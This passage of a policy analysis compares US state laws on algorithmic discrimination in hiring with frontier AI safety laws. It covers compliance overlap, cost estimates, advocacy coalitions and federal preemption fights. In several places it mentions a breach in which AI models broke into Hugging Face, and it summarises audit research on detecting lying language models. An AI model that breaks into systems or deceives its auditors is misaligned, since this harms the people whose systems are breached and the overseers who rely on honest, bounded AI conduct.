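| Notices to applicants | Colorado, Illinois, California, Connecticut, New York City | No |
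| Explanations and reviews after rejections | Colorado; California on request | No |
| Bias audit and published summary | New York City | No |
| Hiring records | Colorado, California | No |

Eight of the twelve are of no use in complying with the other kind of law. The product description is the best candidate for reuse. Colorado's documents for buyers and the frontier laws' transparency reports both cover intended uses and the limits on them, so the company could publish one system card with a chapter on hiring. But the frontier model's intended uses might be as broad as writing and programming, while the product is meant only to rank applicants, so the company would have to write most of that chapter from scratch.

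The other items don't overlap because they cover different subjects. An assessment of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent contains nothing about selection rates for men and women. A merged statute could save some administrative work by putting both assessments in one document with one deadline, but each would still need different specialists.

The California and New York acts make their duties "cumulative" with those under any other law, so a company gets no credit for work it has done on the other subject. This matters less now that Colorado has repealed its 2024 act, because the repeal removed most of the overlap between the two subjects. Under that act, a company that followed the NIST framework for its required risk management program could have used the same process to govern its frontier models.

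### What the cost estimates measure

The figure that opponents of state AI laws cite most often comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. The argument is that state rules slow AI adoption, and that faster adoption would lower the prices the government pays for what it buys and raise tax revenue by making the economy more productive.

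Of the total, $39 billion is savings from cheaper procurement and about $561 billion, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue. The tax figure depends on assumptions about how much state laws slow AI adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and Broadband Breakfast points out that CCIA supplied both. In another calculation, Trevor Wagener, the economist behind the estimate, put the gain at up to $269 billion over a decade, made up of $65 billion in procurement and up to $204 billion in tax (Wagener). This is less than half the first total, mostly because of the choice of assumptions.

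This number would not measure duplication even if it were reliable. It compares a country that has state AI laws with one that has none, so it would include the cost of a duty that only one state imposes. It also describes the federal budget, so a company's spending on notices and reports would appear only indirectly, through its effect on growth.

The same CCIA analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, about one in nine. S&P Global's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures had already counted roughly 1,370 introduced by July 10. Most of these bills concern subjects other than algorithmic discrimination and frontier safety, and following a bill that fails takes some lawyers' time but gives a company no new duty. The totals are therefore a better measure of legislative activity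 than of overlap between states' laws.

Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output because of its 2024 act alone. Colorado repealed that act before it took effect, so no one can check the projection, and the projection should not be applied to the narrower act that replaced it.

California's privacy agency estimated in 2024 that its draft rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The draft also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and the agency narrowed the automated-decision rules before adopting them, so the cost of those rules alone is much lower. Subtracting this figure from CCIA's would be meaningless, because CCIA estimated what the federal government would gain over ten years, not what businesses in one state would spend in one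 year. The agency's estimate at least shows that rules covering a large share of a state's businesses can cost billions. Frontier laws cover too few companies to impose such costs through paperwork alone.

The evidence on small companies is mostly testimony. Kara Lowe, who runs the KC Tech Council in Kansas City, told S&P Global that the chief executives she hears from struggle to plan while the rules are unclear. She said Garmin, which makes fitness devices, has a compliance team for data privacy and AI, which smaller firms cannot afford. Morgan Stevens of The App Association, a trade group for small and medium-sized technology companies, warned of heavy costs but acknowledged that "the full economic impact remains uncertain". Their complaint is plausible for hiring rules, which apply to small firms too, but weak for the frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with more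 than $500 million in revenue.

### Copying the text

States have reduced duplication in frontier law mainly by copying one another's provisions. The RAISE Act has "nearly identical text" to SB 53, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares Chinese rules with those elsewhere. Parts of the legislative findings also match closely. Illinois Representative Daniel Didech said his state's provisions "closely mirror" the other two laws, according to WAND, a local television station.

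The copying came partly from pressure by Governor Hochul, whose proposal for New York included even California's 15-day deadline, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. Lawyers disagree about how much New York's shorter deadline matters. A client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), called the deadline and other provisions "a marked departure" from California's law and presented the act as another distinct state standard. Davis Wright Tremaine treated the three laws as variations on one template.

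The second view fits the warehouse example better. When two states require the same page by different deadlines, a company can send it to both by the earlier one. The shorter deadline is a stricter duty that makes the company work faster, but the company would have to meet it even if New York were the only state with a frontier law. Morrison Foerster's advice to clients is consistent with this view. It suggests that developers preparing for Illinois start by checking and updating the frameworks and transparency reports they wrote for California and New York.

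Laws that share copied text can still become different over time, however. New York's office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState, and California reviews its definitions every year. If California lowered its compute threshold and the other two states did not, a mid-sized developer might have duties only in California. No one has tried copying on the same scale for laws on hiring tools. Colorado's 2024 act was the obvious text to copy, but most states that considered similar bills rejected them.

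### Accepting a federal standard

All three frontier laws have a clause that would let a developer follow a federal standard in place of a state duty. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, the state treats it as meeting California's reporting rules for as long as it does so. If the developer then falls short of the federal standard, it violates the California act.

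Because a guidance document can qualify, a state could accept a federal standard that is otherwise voluntary. State law would then bind any developer that chose that standard, and the state attorney general could enforce it.

New York's clause works much the same way, but the developer must send the state's office a copy of each federal report when it files it. This keeps New York informed at almost no cost to the developer. Illinois's clause is more demanding because it adds a condition on audits, but it is also more generous because following the federal standard can satisfy duties beyond incident reporting. The Illinois agency must designate standards that qualify, whereas California and New York may decline to.

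Congress has not yet passed a frontier law for the states to accept, so these clauses save no one any work at present. The three states also don't accept reports filed under each other's laws, although the contents are the same. A one-sentence amendment saying that a copy of a New York report satisfies California's rule would remove the repetition without any action by Congress. It would save developers only a few hours per incident, which may be why no one has made it a priority.

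Colorado's provisions for lenders' federal notices and for insurers take the same approach more narrowly. They help more than the frontier clauses do because the rules they rely on already exist.

### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if it follows a recognized framework. This appeals to companies with many regulators because one program can count in several places. If five states all gave a defense to companies that followed the NIST framework, a lender could rely on one program in all five.

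Colorado offered a limited defense of this kind in 2024 and dropped it in 2026, but it also dropped most of the duties the defense applied to, which reduced the loss to companies. Texas still has one, which relies on NIST's generative AI profile. The frontier laws have none, but they require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A company could therefore use the NIST profile to organize its work on bias and weapons risks, describe that work under the California and New York laws, and cite it in its defense in Texas.

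A safe harbor can hurt the people the law is meant to protect. Because NIST's framework sets no limit on bias, a company might follow every step and still use a tool that rejects women at twice the rate of men. If following the steps were a complete defense, those women would lose their claim so that the company could save on paperwork. Colorado's old defense avoided the worst of this because it never applied to private discrimination suits.

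### Whether one auditor can serve both laws

California passed two laws in 2026 that could support outside checks for algorithmic discrimination or frontier AI safety. SB 813 deals with independent verification, in which a private organization checks an AI system against set standards. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.

Both bills began in 2025. The early text of SB 813 made a certificate useful in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage, so it suited developers worried about dangerous systems much better than employers accused of bias. The early text of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, the author of several bills on automated decisions, covered auditors of any AI system whose audit a state statute required, whatever the subject. Under these early designs, AB 1405's registry can serve both bias and safety audits, while SB 813's verification serves mainly safety.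 But neither SB 53 nor California's employment regulations requires an audit, so the registry would have few compulsory audits to cover until the legislature creates some.

A shared registry also doesn't mean that one audit can do both jobs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make, and their computing capacity. In one task, which used 1,650 simple classifiers, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and more capacity improved the estimate more than deeper access did. In another task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input, and access to the model's internal layers was decisive.

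In a third task, detecting lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer helped a great deal and further access added little. The fairness test used artificial data with only five inputs, so its results may not carry over to a commercial hiring tool, and no task tested for weapons knowledge. The results still suggest that lawmakers should not write a single rule on auditors' access for both discrimination and frontier safety. A bias auditor may do well with plenty of applicant data and no access to the model's internals, but an auditor who suspects that a developer or its model is concealing something needs that access.

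Registration would not give auditors that access. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, worked from seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved (Goyal et al.). Illinois's auditors will see more of a developer's documents, but they won't calculate selection rates for hiring tools, so a company that sells such a tool will still need a separate audit for its New York City customers.

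## Who campaigns for which law

Trade associations tend to oppose both kinds of state AI law, while different groups campaign for each. Critics of separate statutes think this fragments the coalition, because groups that would have defended one joint law defend only their own, or do nothing when a sponsor trades the other away.

Supporters do much of their work after a legislator introduces a bill. They testify, write letters and press the sponsor to refuse the cuts that opponents ask for. If one bill covered both biased decisions and catastrophes, a safety group that wanted incident reports would have a reason to defend the bias tests too, because if the bill failed, it would get neither. With two bills, the group can stop work once the safety bill passes. A governor can also sign the cheaper bill and veto the other, and hear complaints from only some of the people who wanted AI regulated.

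Separate bills can also prevent quarrels between groups that disagree about which harm matters more. A joint bill would force these groups to decide whose proposed duties to drop if the sponsor needed more votes. With separate bills, each group can work on its own and perhaps endorse the other's. A joint bill would also attract the opponents of both halves.

### Three California bills

California offers the best evidence because legislative staff list the organizations for and against a bill in its analysis. In 2025 lawmakers considered one frontier bill, SB 53, and two major bills on automated decisions. The lists are in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's *AB 1018* and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025). The counts below leave out two opponents of AB 1018 that seem to be listed twice.

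| | SB 53, frontier safety | AB 1018, consequential decisions | SB 7, automated decisions at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 48 | 57 | 55 |
| Supporters who also backed SB 53 | Not applicable | 7 | 5 |
| Opponents | 8 | 83 | 70 |
| Opponents who also opposed SB 53 | Not applicable | 7 | 5 |
| Assembly vote in 2025 | 45–7 | 50–16 | 45–17 |
| Outcome | Governor signed it | Died in the Senate in 2026 | Governor vetoed it |

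Seven of SB 53's 48 supporters also backed AB 1018: Common Sense Media, Economic Security California Action, Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, the state labor federation and the state branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). Tech Oversight, which appears on the two lists under slightly different names, may be an eighth. Only the labor federation, SEIU and TechEquity backed all three bills. The two bills on automated decisions shared 18 supporters.

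By a rough count, a third of SB 53's supporters work mainly on AI safety, among them the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the youth group Encode. None of these groups is on the list of supporters for AB 1018 or SB 7. Nor were they on the May 2026 list for SB 7's successor, SB 947, which was mostly unions, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026). Consumer Reports, the Greenlining Institute and EPIC backed AB 1018 but are not on the list for SB 53.

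Supporters of the automated-decision bills backed the frontier safety bill more often than the reverse. SEIU and TechEquity sponsored AB 1018, the labor federation sponsored SB 7, and all three backed SB 53. Of SB 53's three sponsors, only Economic Security California Action backed AB 1018, and none backed SB 7. Labor had its own reasons to support SB 53, which protects employees who report dangers and gives labor organizations three of the 14 seats on the body planning CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Neither automated-decision bill offered safety groups anything comparable.

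The lists therefore confirm that supporters are divided, but they don't show that a joint bill would have done better. If every group had kept its position, a bill combining SB 53 and AB 1018 would have had 98 supporters, about twice as many as SB 53 alone, but 84 opponents instead of eight. That would have left the frontier rules worse off. AB 1018 might have benefited more, since it already had nearly all of those opponents and would have gained 41 supporters.

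Lawmakers divided less sharply than the groups did. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, voted for SB 7. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1018, chaired the committee that had approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0. Republicans differed more in how they voted on the two bills. All nine senators who voted against SB 7 in September 2025 had voted for SB 53 in May, when it passed the Senate 37–0. The Assembly later rewrote SB 53, so the May vote is weak evidence of how those senators viewed the final text. But the Assembly voted on the two bills one day apart, and although each got 45 votes in favor, ten more members voted against SB 7 than against SB 53.

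### What the lists leave out

A list of a bill's supporters gives the same weight to a labor federation and to a start-up with a handful of staff. It shows which groups sent letters, but not which ones also lobbied legislators for months. A group missing from the list isn't necessarily indifferent to the bill. A small research organization may have nobody in Sacramento, and may have signed on to SB 53 only because a sponsor asked.

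The lists also go out of date quickly. Staff verified the Senate's list for SB 53 on September 9, 2025, and it omits the bill's best-known corporate supporter, Anthropic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing two days later, includes Anthropic, but the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. The employers' letter against SB 7 objects to a right for workers to sue that the Assembly had already removed.

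Lists of supporters and opponents often leave out the conditions attached to a group's position. The Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, opposed AB 1018 "unless it is amended" to exclude the judicial branch (*Senate Floor Alert*, 2025). The floor analysis lists the council as an opponent without that condition.

The University of California is perhaps the clearest case of an organization that a joint bill would have forced to choose. It supported SB 53, under which the state must try to house CalCompute at the university. It opposed AB 1018, which its health system estimated would cost $42 million initially and about $24 million after that. Neither position is strong evidence of the university's views on bias or catastrophe.

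### What industry accepted and what it fought

Seven of SB 53's eight registered opponents also opposed AB 1018, while seven of its 48 supporters also supported AB 1018. Four business groups opposed all three bills: the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. The opposition was therefore much less divided than the support, although SB 53 had too few opponents for the proportions to mean much.

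The trade groups did not treat the bills alike, however. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) took an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53 in a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. They argued that:

- the law should depend on a model's risk and not its developer's revenue, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models;
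- a developer should not answer for models that strangers have substantially modified;
- hackers or foreign governments might obtain the confidential risk summaries that developers send to the state;
- existing law already protects whistleblowers; and
- a $1 million fine was too much for what might be a paperwork error, and companies should have at least 60 days to fix a violation.

By then, lawmakers had already made many cuts to SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold exempted more developers, despite the complaint that the bill ignored small ones. Lawmakers also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. That concession mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging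 Face without injuring anyone.

Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, supported SB 53. It told the committee that the bill would formalize what it and other frontier developers were already doing, and would keep competitors from cutting back on safety disclosure to get ahead. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It said frontier safety was ideally a federal matter but that AI would keep advancing whether or not there was "consensus in Washington". OpenAI put more weight on a uniform rule. In its August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, it asked him to align the state's requirements with federal and international ones. It did not ask California to strengthen SB 53 until after the Hugging Face breach.

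AB 1018 drew different and far more numerous opponents, including banks, insurers, hospitals, staffing agencies, retailers and Los Angeles County. Most of them would have been deployers. Credit unions and other lenders wrote that federal law already makes them explain a denial and let borrowers dispute the data. They added that human appeals would require a kind of manual underwriting that mortgage lenders have not regularly used for nearly thirty years. Public agencies objected to the cost, which legislative staff estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the state. That estimate is doubtful. LAist reported that the state's Department of Technology had concluded that no state agency used high-risk automated systems, though that finding is also hard to believe.

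Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 in September 2025. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), Samantha Gordon of TechEquity said that the "massive industry opposition to these basic rights" showed how important it was to pass the bill. The bill came back in August 2026 in a much weaker form. The Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) reports that the new text dropped impact assessments and third-party audits, tied most explanations and corrections to adverse outcomes, and gave companies 30 days instead of five to send certain notices.

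These changes brought AB 1018 close to Colorado's 2026 act, but business groups still opposed it. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026) said the bill should cover only tools that replace people in important decisions. It also objected to the notices, the rights to correct and appeal, the lack of a 60-day cure period, and enforcement by anyone other than the attorney general. The alert called Colorado's experience "a warning, not a roadmap", but argued that California should have copied Colorado's enforcement rules. The bill missed the Senate's end-of-session deadline, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

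Separate bills make it easy for a developer to accept disclosure about catastrophic risk without taking on duties about discrimination. Anthropic could endorse SB 53 without taking a public position on AB 1018, and it is not listed among that bill's supporters or opponents. No frontier developer is listed by name, but several belong to trade groups that are. At least one developer, xAI, has fought discrimination duties directly. According to EPIC, its lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 act specifically challenges the requirements on algorithmic discrimination, on free speech and equal protection grounds.

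Still, developers' preferences probably affected the outcome of AB 1018 less than the number of businesses it would have regulated. Its opponents objected to its disclosure requirements, such as notices and explanations, as well as its duties to prevent bias. A lender or a hospital had nothing to gain from a deal in which Anthropic accepted both kinds of rule. Anthropic might also have withdrawn its support for SB 53 under such a deal, since it supported the bill partly because it would change little.

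Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7 within weeks of each other. The labor federation had backed both. This is the nearest thing in California to a trade of one cause for the other, but the reasons in his veto message concern only SB 7. He called its notice rules unfocused, defended the use of customer ratings, as employers had, and wanted to see first how well the privacy agency's new regulations worked. If SB 53 had included SB 7's duties, he would have had the same objections, and so a reason to veto the frontier rules too.

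### Connecticut, New York and Colorado

Connecticut's SB 5 puts some rules on both subjects in one act, so supporters and opponents had a single text to argue over. CCIA (2026) opposed it before the committee hearing in March. CTA (2026) asked the House in April to narrow it and match it to emerging national standards. Governor Ned Lamont later signed the bill, although NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, had asked him to veto it. NetChoice argued that the bill duplicated existing consumer protection and privacy law and added to a patchwork of state rules while federal leaders were working on uniform rules.

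The text he signed contained little for opponents of discrimination duties to object to. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that SB 5 requires no risk assessments and does not address "algorithmic discrimination" by name. Craven (2025) reported in *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* that, a year earlier, supporters of a broad AI bill cut its most controversial sections, including a ban on algorithmic discrimination, before it passed the Senate 32–4. Senator Winfield called the result a "glaring hole". Putting several subjects in one bill therefore did not stop sponsors from giving one up, and the concession did not get the bill enacted that year.

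The Consumer Federation of America led a letter against Connecticut's SB 1249, also signed by EPIC, TechEquity and Access Humboldt, a community media group. The groups objected that the bill's few mentions of discrimination only repeated existing law, and that it relieved developers of nearly all responsibility. No AI safety group signed, but the letter shows how a joint bill can divide its expected supporters. If SB 1249 had included strong frontier rules, safety groups would have had to choose between supporting those rules and siding with the consumer groups.

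SB 5's sponsors now want Connecticut to do more on frontier safety. *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law* (Connecticut Senate Democrats, 2026) calls for similar action in 2027 and describes the Illinois law as "industry-supported". The senators have not been able to describe any broad law on automated decisions that way.

In New York, the governor and the sponsors settled the final text of the RAISE Act in private, so there is less public evidence of who pushed for what. The version of the act that California's Assembly committee described in September 2025 protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, but the amended act protects neither. Governor Hochul's wish to match California can't explain this change, because California's law protects employees. New York's labor law may have made the section seem unnecessary. Whatever the reason, frontier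 groups also give up one another's priorities, in this case protection for workers.

Colorado's rewrite involved only the discrimination side. EPIC objected that SB 26-189 removed "many important safety and testing requirements", exempted many industries and did not let people sue. Safety groups had no provision to protect in the 2024 act. If it had contained a frontier chapter, they would have joined the negotiations, but they might have used their influence to save that chapter and given up the impact assessments. The fragmentation argument assumes that they would have defended both.

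Colorado's retreat also shows that a defeat in one state can hurt supporters in another. EPIC joined 48 organizations in a letter supporting California's AB 1018, and EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) recommended the bill partly by comparing it with the Colorado act. A year later, CalChamber used the same comparison against the bill.

### Allies against federal preemption

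Federal attempts to block state laws have brought the two sides together more than any state bill has. In 2025, 40 attorneys general, hundreds of state legislators and hundreds of public interest organizations opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Congress was considering, according to EPIC. The attorneys general came from both parties and included Colorado's Phil Weiser, who was to enforce the state's AI act. Governor Polis, who had signed that act, supported the moratorium. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1.

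That coalition had an easier job than one campaigning for a joint law. The moratorium threatened hiring rules, frontier rules, chatbot rules and deepfake laws, so its opponents did not have to agree on which of them mattered or what any of them should require. Many also wanted only to defend the states' right to legislate. The vote therefore shows that groups with different priorities can stop a bill together, but not whether they could agree on the text of one.

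The House discussion draft of June 2026 was a harder test because it would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, including the frontier laws, but not laws on how people use them. If groups care only about their own statutes, safety groups would be expected to fight the draft, while consumer and civil rights groups, whose laws were mostly unaffected, would be expected to stay out of it.

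Safety groups fought the bipartisan draft, which would preempt state AI laws for three years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group had already begun an advertising campaign in the Massachusetts district of Lori Trahan, the draft's Democratic co-author. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also opposed the draft, though he welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk.

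Their arguments went beyond their own laws. Steinhauser said that states had done far more than the draft would on "child safety and consumer protections", and Carson spoke of protecting families and communities. Neither man mentioned hiring or lending in the statements that Roll Call quoted. Child safety appeals to legislators of both parties, so a safety group gains more allies by raising it than it would by defending impact assessments for employers. Some safety groups also claimed that the preemption clause would reach further than its wording suggested, which would give other groups a reason to worry.

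Roll Call quoted no union or consumer group on the draft. Unions could weigh preemption against the draft's provisions on AI's effects on workers. EPIC, a consumer group, opposed the draft, as it had every earlier attempt at preemption. The June reaction is therefore better evidence of common cause between consumer and safety groups than the vote on the moratorium, but that evidence comes from one consumer group and from safety groups whose own laws were under threat.

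### Fiefia's division between Washington and the states

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, has suggested a different division of authority. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he told a conference in December that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. He opposes broad preemption and objected to a federal frontier bill's three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

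This division is sensible. A pandemic started with a model's help would spread beyond Utah, and a state has little ability to investigate weapons risks. Families who want something done about a chatbot or a faked video can more easily reach a state legislator than a member of Congress. Fiefia has himself tried to regulate frontier models, with a Utah bill that would have required developers to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 and plans to bring it back, but under his division the federal government would take over the subject once Congress acted.

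His examples leave out people rejected by hiring or lending software. His division would let states protect them, since discrimination is ordinarily considered a consumer harm. But states can already do that, and most have not. A rejected applicant in Denver would still have Colorado's notice and review rights, but one in a state without such a law would have only older civil rights law and no way to learn that software had scored her. If Congress passed strong frontier rules in return for leaving the rest to the states, the second applicant would gain nothing, and people who might have pushed for her protection would have less to bargain with.

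Federal and state law might also both fail to cover some harms from frontier models. The Hugging Face breach, for example, was neither a catastrophe under the usual definitions nor an injury to a consumer. If Congress took over frontier safety and kept the states' threshold for a catastrophe, California could no longer widen its reporting rule to cover the next such breach, and the federal law might not cover it either.

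Under the division, discrimination bills would probably lose little support from safety groups, which have seldom backed them. Labor and TechEquity, however, have worked on both subjects in Sacramento. With frontier law settled in Washington, they might have more time for automated decisions in California, but they would lose the chance to ask for both kinds of law at once.

The other panelists disagreed with Fiefia's position. CCIA head Matt Schruers wanted one consistent national approach and warned that smaller businesses would bear the heaviest costs of conflicting state rules. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally, which could cover discrimination if lawmakers chose a state like Illinois as the model. None of the three was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

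## Federal challenges to the two kinds of law

Fiefia wants Congress and the states to divide AI regulation, but so far federal officials have mostly tried to override state laws. Their attempts test another argument for separate statutes, that if a court or Congress removes one law, the other will survive. The Trump administration has targeted discrimination law, above all Colorado's. The leading bill in Congress would instead override frontier law and leave most discrimination law alone.

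| Federal measure | Effect on discrimination law | Effect on frontier law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Criticizes Colorado's 2024 act | Could reach disclosure duties | In force; cannot itself void a state law |
| Justice Department's claim in xAI's lawsuit | Attacks Colorado's 2024 act | None | On hold |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | Attacks laws like Colorado's 2024 act | Little | Proposed |
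| June 2026 House draft | Mostly spares it | Replaces state duties for three years | Draft only |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Mostly spares it | Bars new duties in three areas | In committee |
| Rep. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Mostly spares it | Overrides only weaker laws | Outline |

### Executive Order 14365

In *Executive Order 14365* (2025), President Trump complained that fifty different regimes burden start-ups, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that state laws make companies "embed ideological bias within models". He named no frontier law, and his one example was Colorado's 2024 act, which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results".

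A president can't repeal state laws, so Trump directed federal agencies to act against them. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, which must include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The first category matches Trump's complaint about Colorado's law, and the second could include SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure requirements.

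States on the list lose access to certain leftover money in the federal broadband program, known as non-deployment funds. Trump also told agencies to consider limiting other discretionary grants to states that don't pass a conflicting AI law or, if they already have one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while they receive the grant.

Separate statutes do little to protect a state from this kind of pressure, because the penalty applies to the state as a whole. If Commerce listed Illinois for its law on AI in hiring, Illinois would lose the same broadband money no matter how harmless its frontier law was. The state could agree to stop enforcing the hiring law and keep the frontier one, but a state with a single act could make the same promise about one chapter of it.

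Commerce missed its March 11 deadline and had still not released the list by April 29, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The delay also held up the part of the order closest to the frontier laws, in which Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission has 90 days to begin doing so after Commerce publishes its list.

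### xAI's claims against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court to block the 2024 act. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company described its chatbot, Grok, as a high-risk system under the act because customers can use it to screen resumes and process mortgage applications. Colorado has not filed an answer, so the replies below are ones the state could make.

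xAI's main claim relies on the First Amendment, and it treats Grok's answers as the company's speech. The act imposed a duty of care on answers used in decisions about jobs, credit or housing but none on answers about protein folding or computer code. To xAI, that meant the state was regulating speech by subject. The act also exempted tools that widen an applicant pool to increase diversity, so in xAI's view the state permitted some unequal outcomes and forbade others according to its own opinions. Courts usually uphold laws of this kind only if the state chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. xAI argued that Colorado had not. The act covered unintended statistical gaps and minor uses such as drafting interview questions, and older civil rights law already banned intentional discrimination.

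Colorado's best reply is that the act regulated decisions about people. A lender that refuses a loan because of a score of 52 is doing business with the applicant, and discrimination law has long applied to hiring tests and credit scores without being treated as censorship. The act also covered only "unlawful" differences, so xAI overstated its reach by describing it as a ban on raw statistical imbalances. But the state's reply is stronger for a purpose-built scoring tool than for a chatbot. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI says it might have to redesign, retrain or constrain the whole model to comply.

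A second First Amendment claim concerns the act's disclosure requirements, under which xAI would have had to tell its customers, the public and the attorney general how it tests for and reduces algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued that requiring a company to state even plain facts is compelled speech. It said the disclosures were unnecessary because AI laboratories and academics already publish studies of bias, and Colorado could test the models itself.

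States often require product disclosures, and under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, courts review them leniently when they are factual and uncontroversial. xAI argued in advance that Colorado could not use this defense, because the case covers only misleading advertising and because judging the risk of "algorithmic discrimination" means adopting Colorado's contested view of fairness.

xAI also called the act unconstitutionally vague, because lawmakers had not adequately defined terms such as "high-risk" and had left the attorney general to settle their meaning through rules. Colorado could answer that reasonable care is a familiar standard and that a company could earn a presumption of compliance by carrying out specific duties. But xAI had a fair complaint about timing, since the act was due to start on June 30 and the state had not yet adopted final rules.

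xAI's interstate commerce claim concerns the act's reach beyond Colorado. The company has its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado, yet the act would have applied to any covered decision about a Colorado resident, wherever xAI built or ran the model. xAI said this amounted to regulating business in other states, and that the cost of retraining a model used nationwide would far exceed any local benefit.

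### The Justice Department's claim

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government intervene in an equal protection case that it certifies as generally important. Colorado did not oppose the request, and the judge granted it the same day. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never intervened in a challenge to state AI regulation before. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) called it the first federal move against a state AI law under Trump's order. The intervention is probably connected to the order, but not formally. Cooper and colleagues point out that the department's announcement did not mention the task force and that its complaint left out effects on interstate commerce, one of the grounds Trump had listed.

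The department relied entirely on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how government may classify people by race, sex and similar traits. The first of its two claims was that the act compelled discrimination by making companies prevent unintended disparate impact. For example, the resume scorer passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. If the employer has interview slots for 90 people and equalizes the pass rates, 45 men and 45 women pass, so 15 men lose places. Under the department's argument, the employer would be making that change because of sex, and a state may not push it to do so.

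Second, the department claimed that the act's diversity exemption authorized forms of discrimination "designed to advance 'diversity'" (Justice Department, 2026). Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, said such laws make companies infect their products with "woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion programs.

Employers can often fix a biased tool without adjusting results by sex, contrary to the assumption behind the first claim. They can drop an input that does not predict job performance, such as an unexplained career gap, and apply the same test to everyone. The 2024 act required reasonable care and set no target for equal rates. On the second claim, Colorado could reply that exempting conduct from one statute does not make it legal. An employer that rejected white applicants because of their race would still have violated federal civil rights law.

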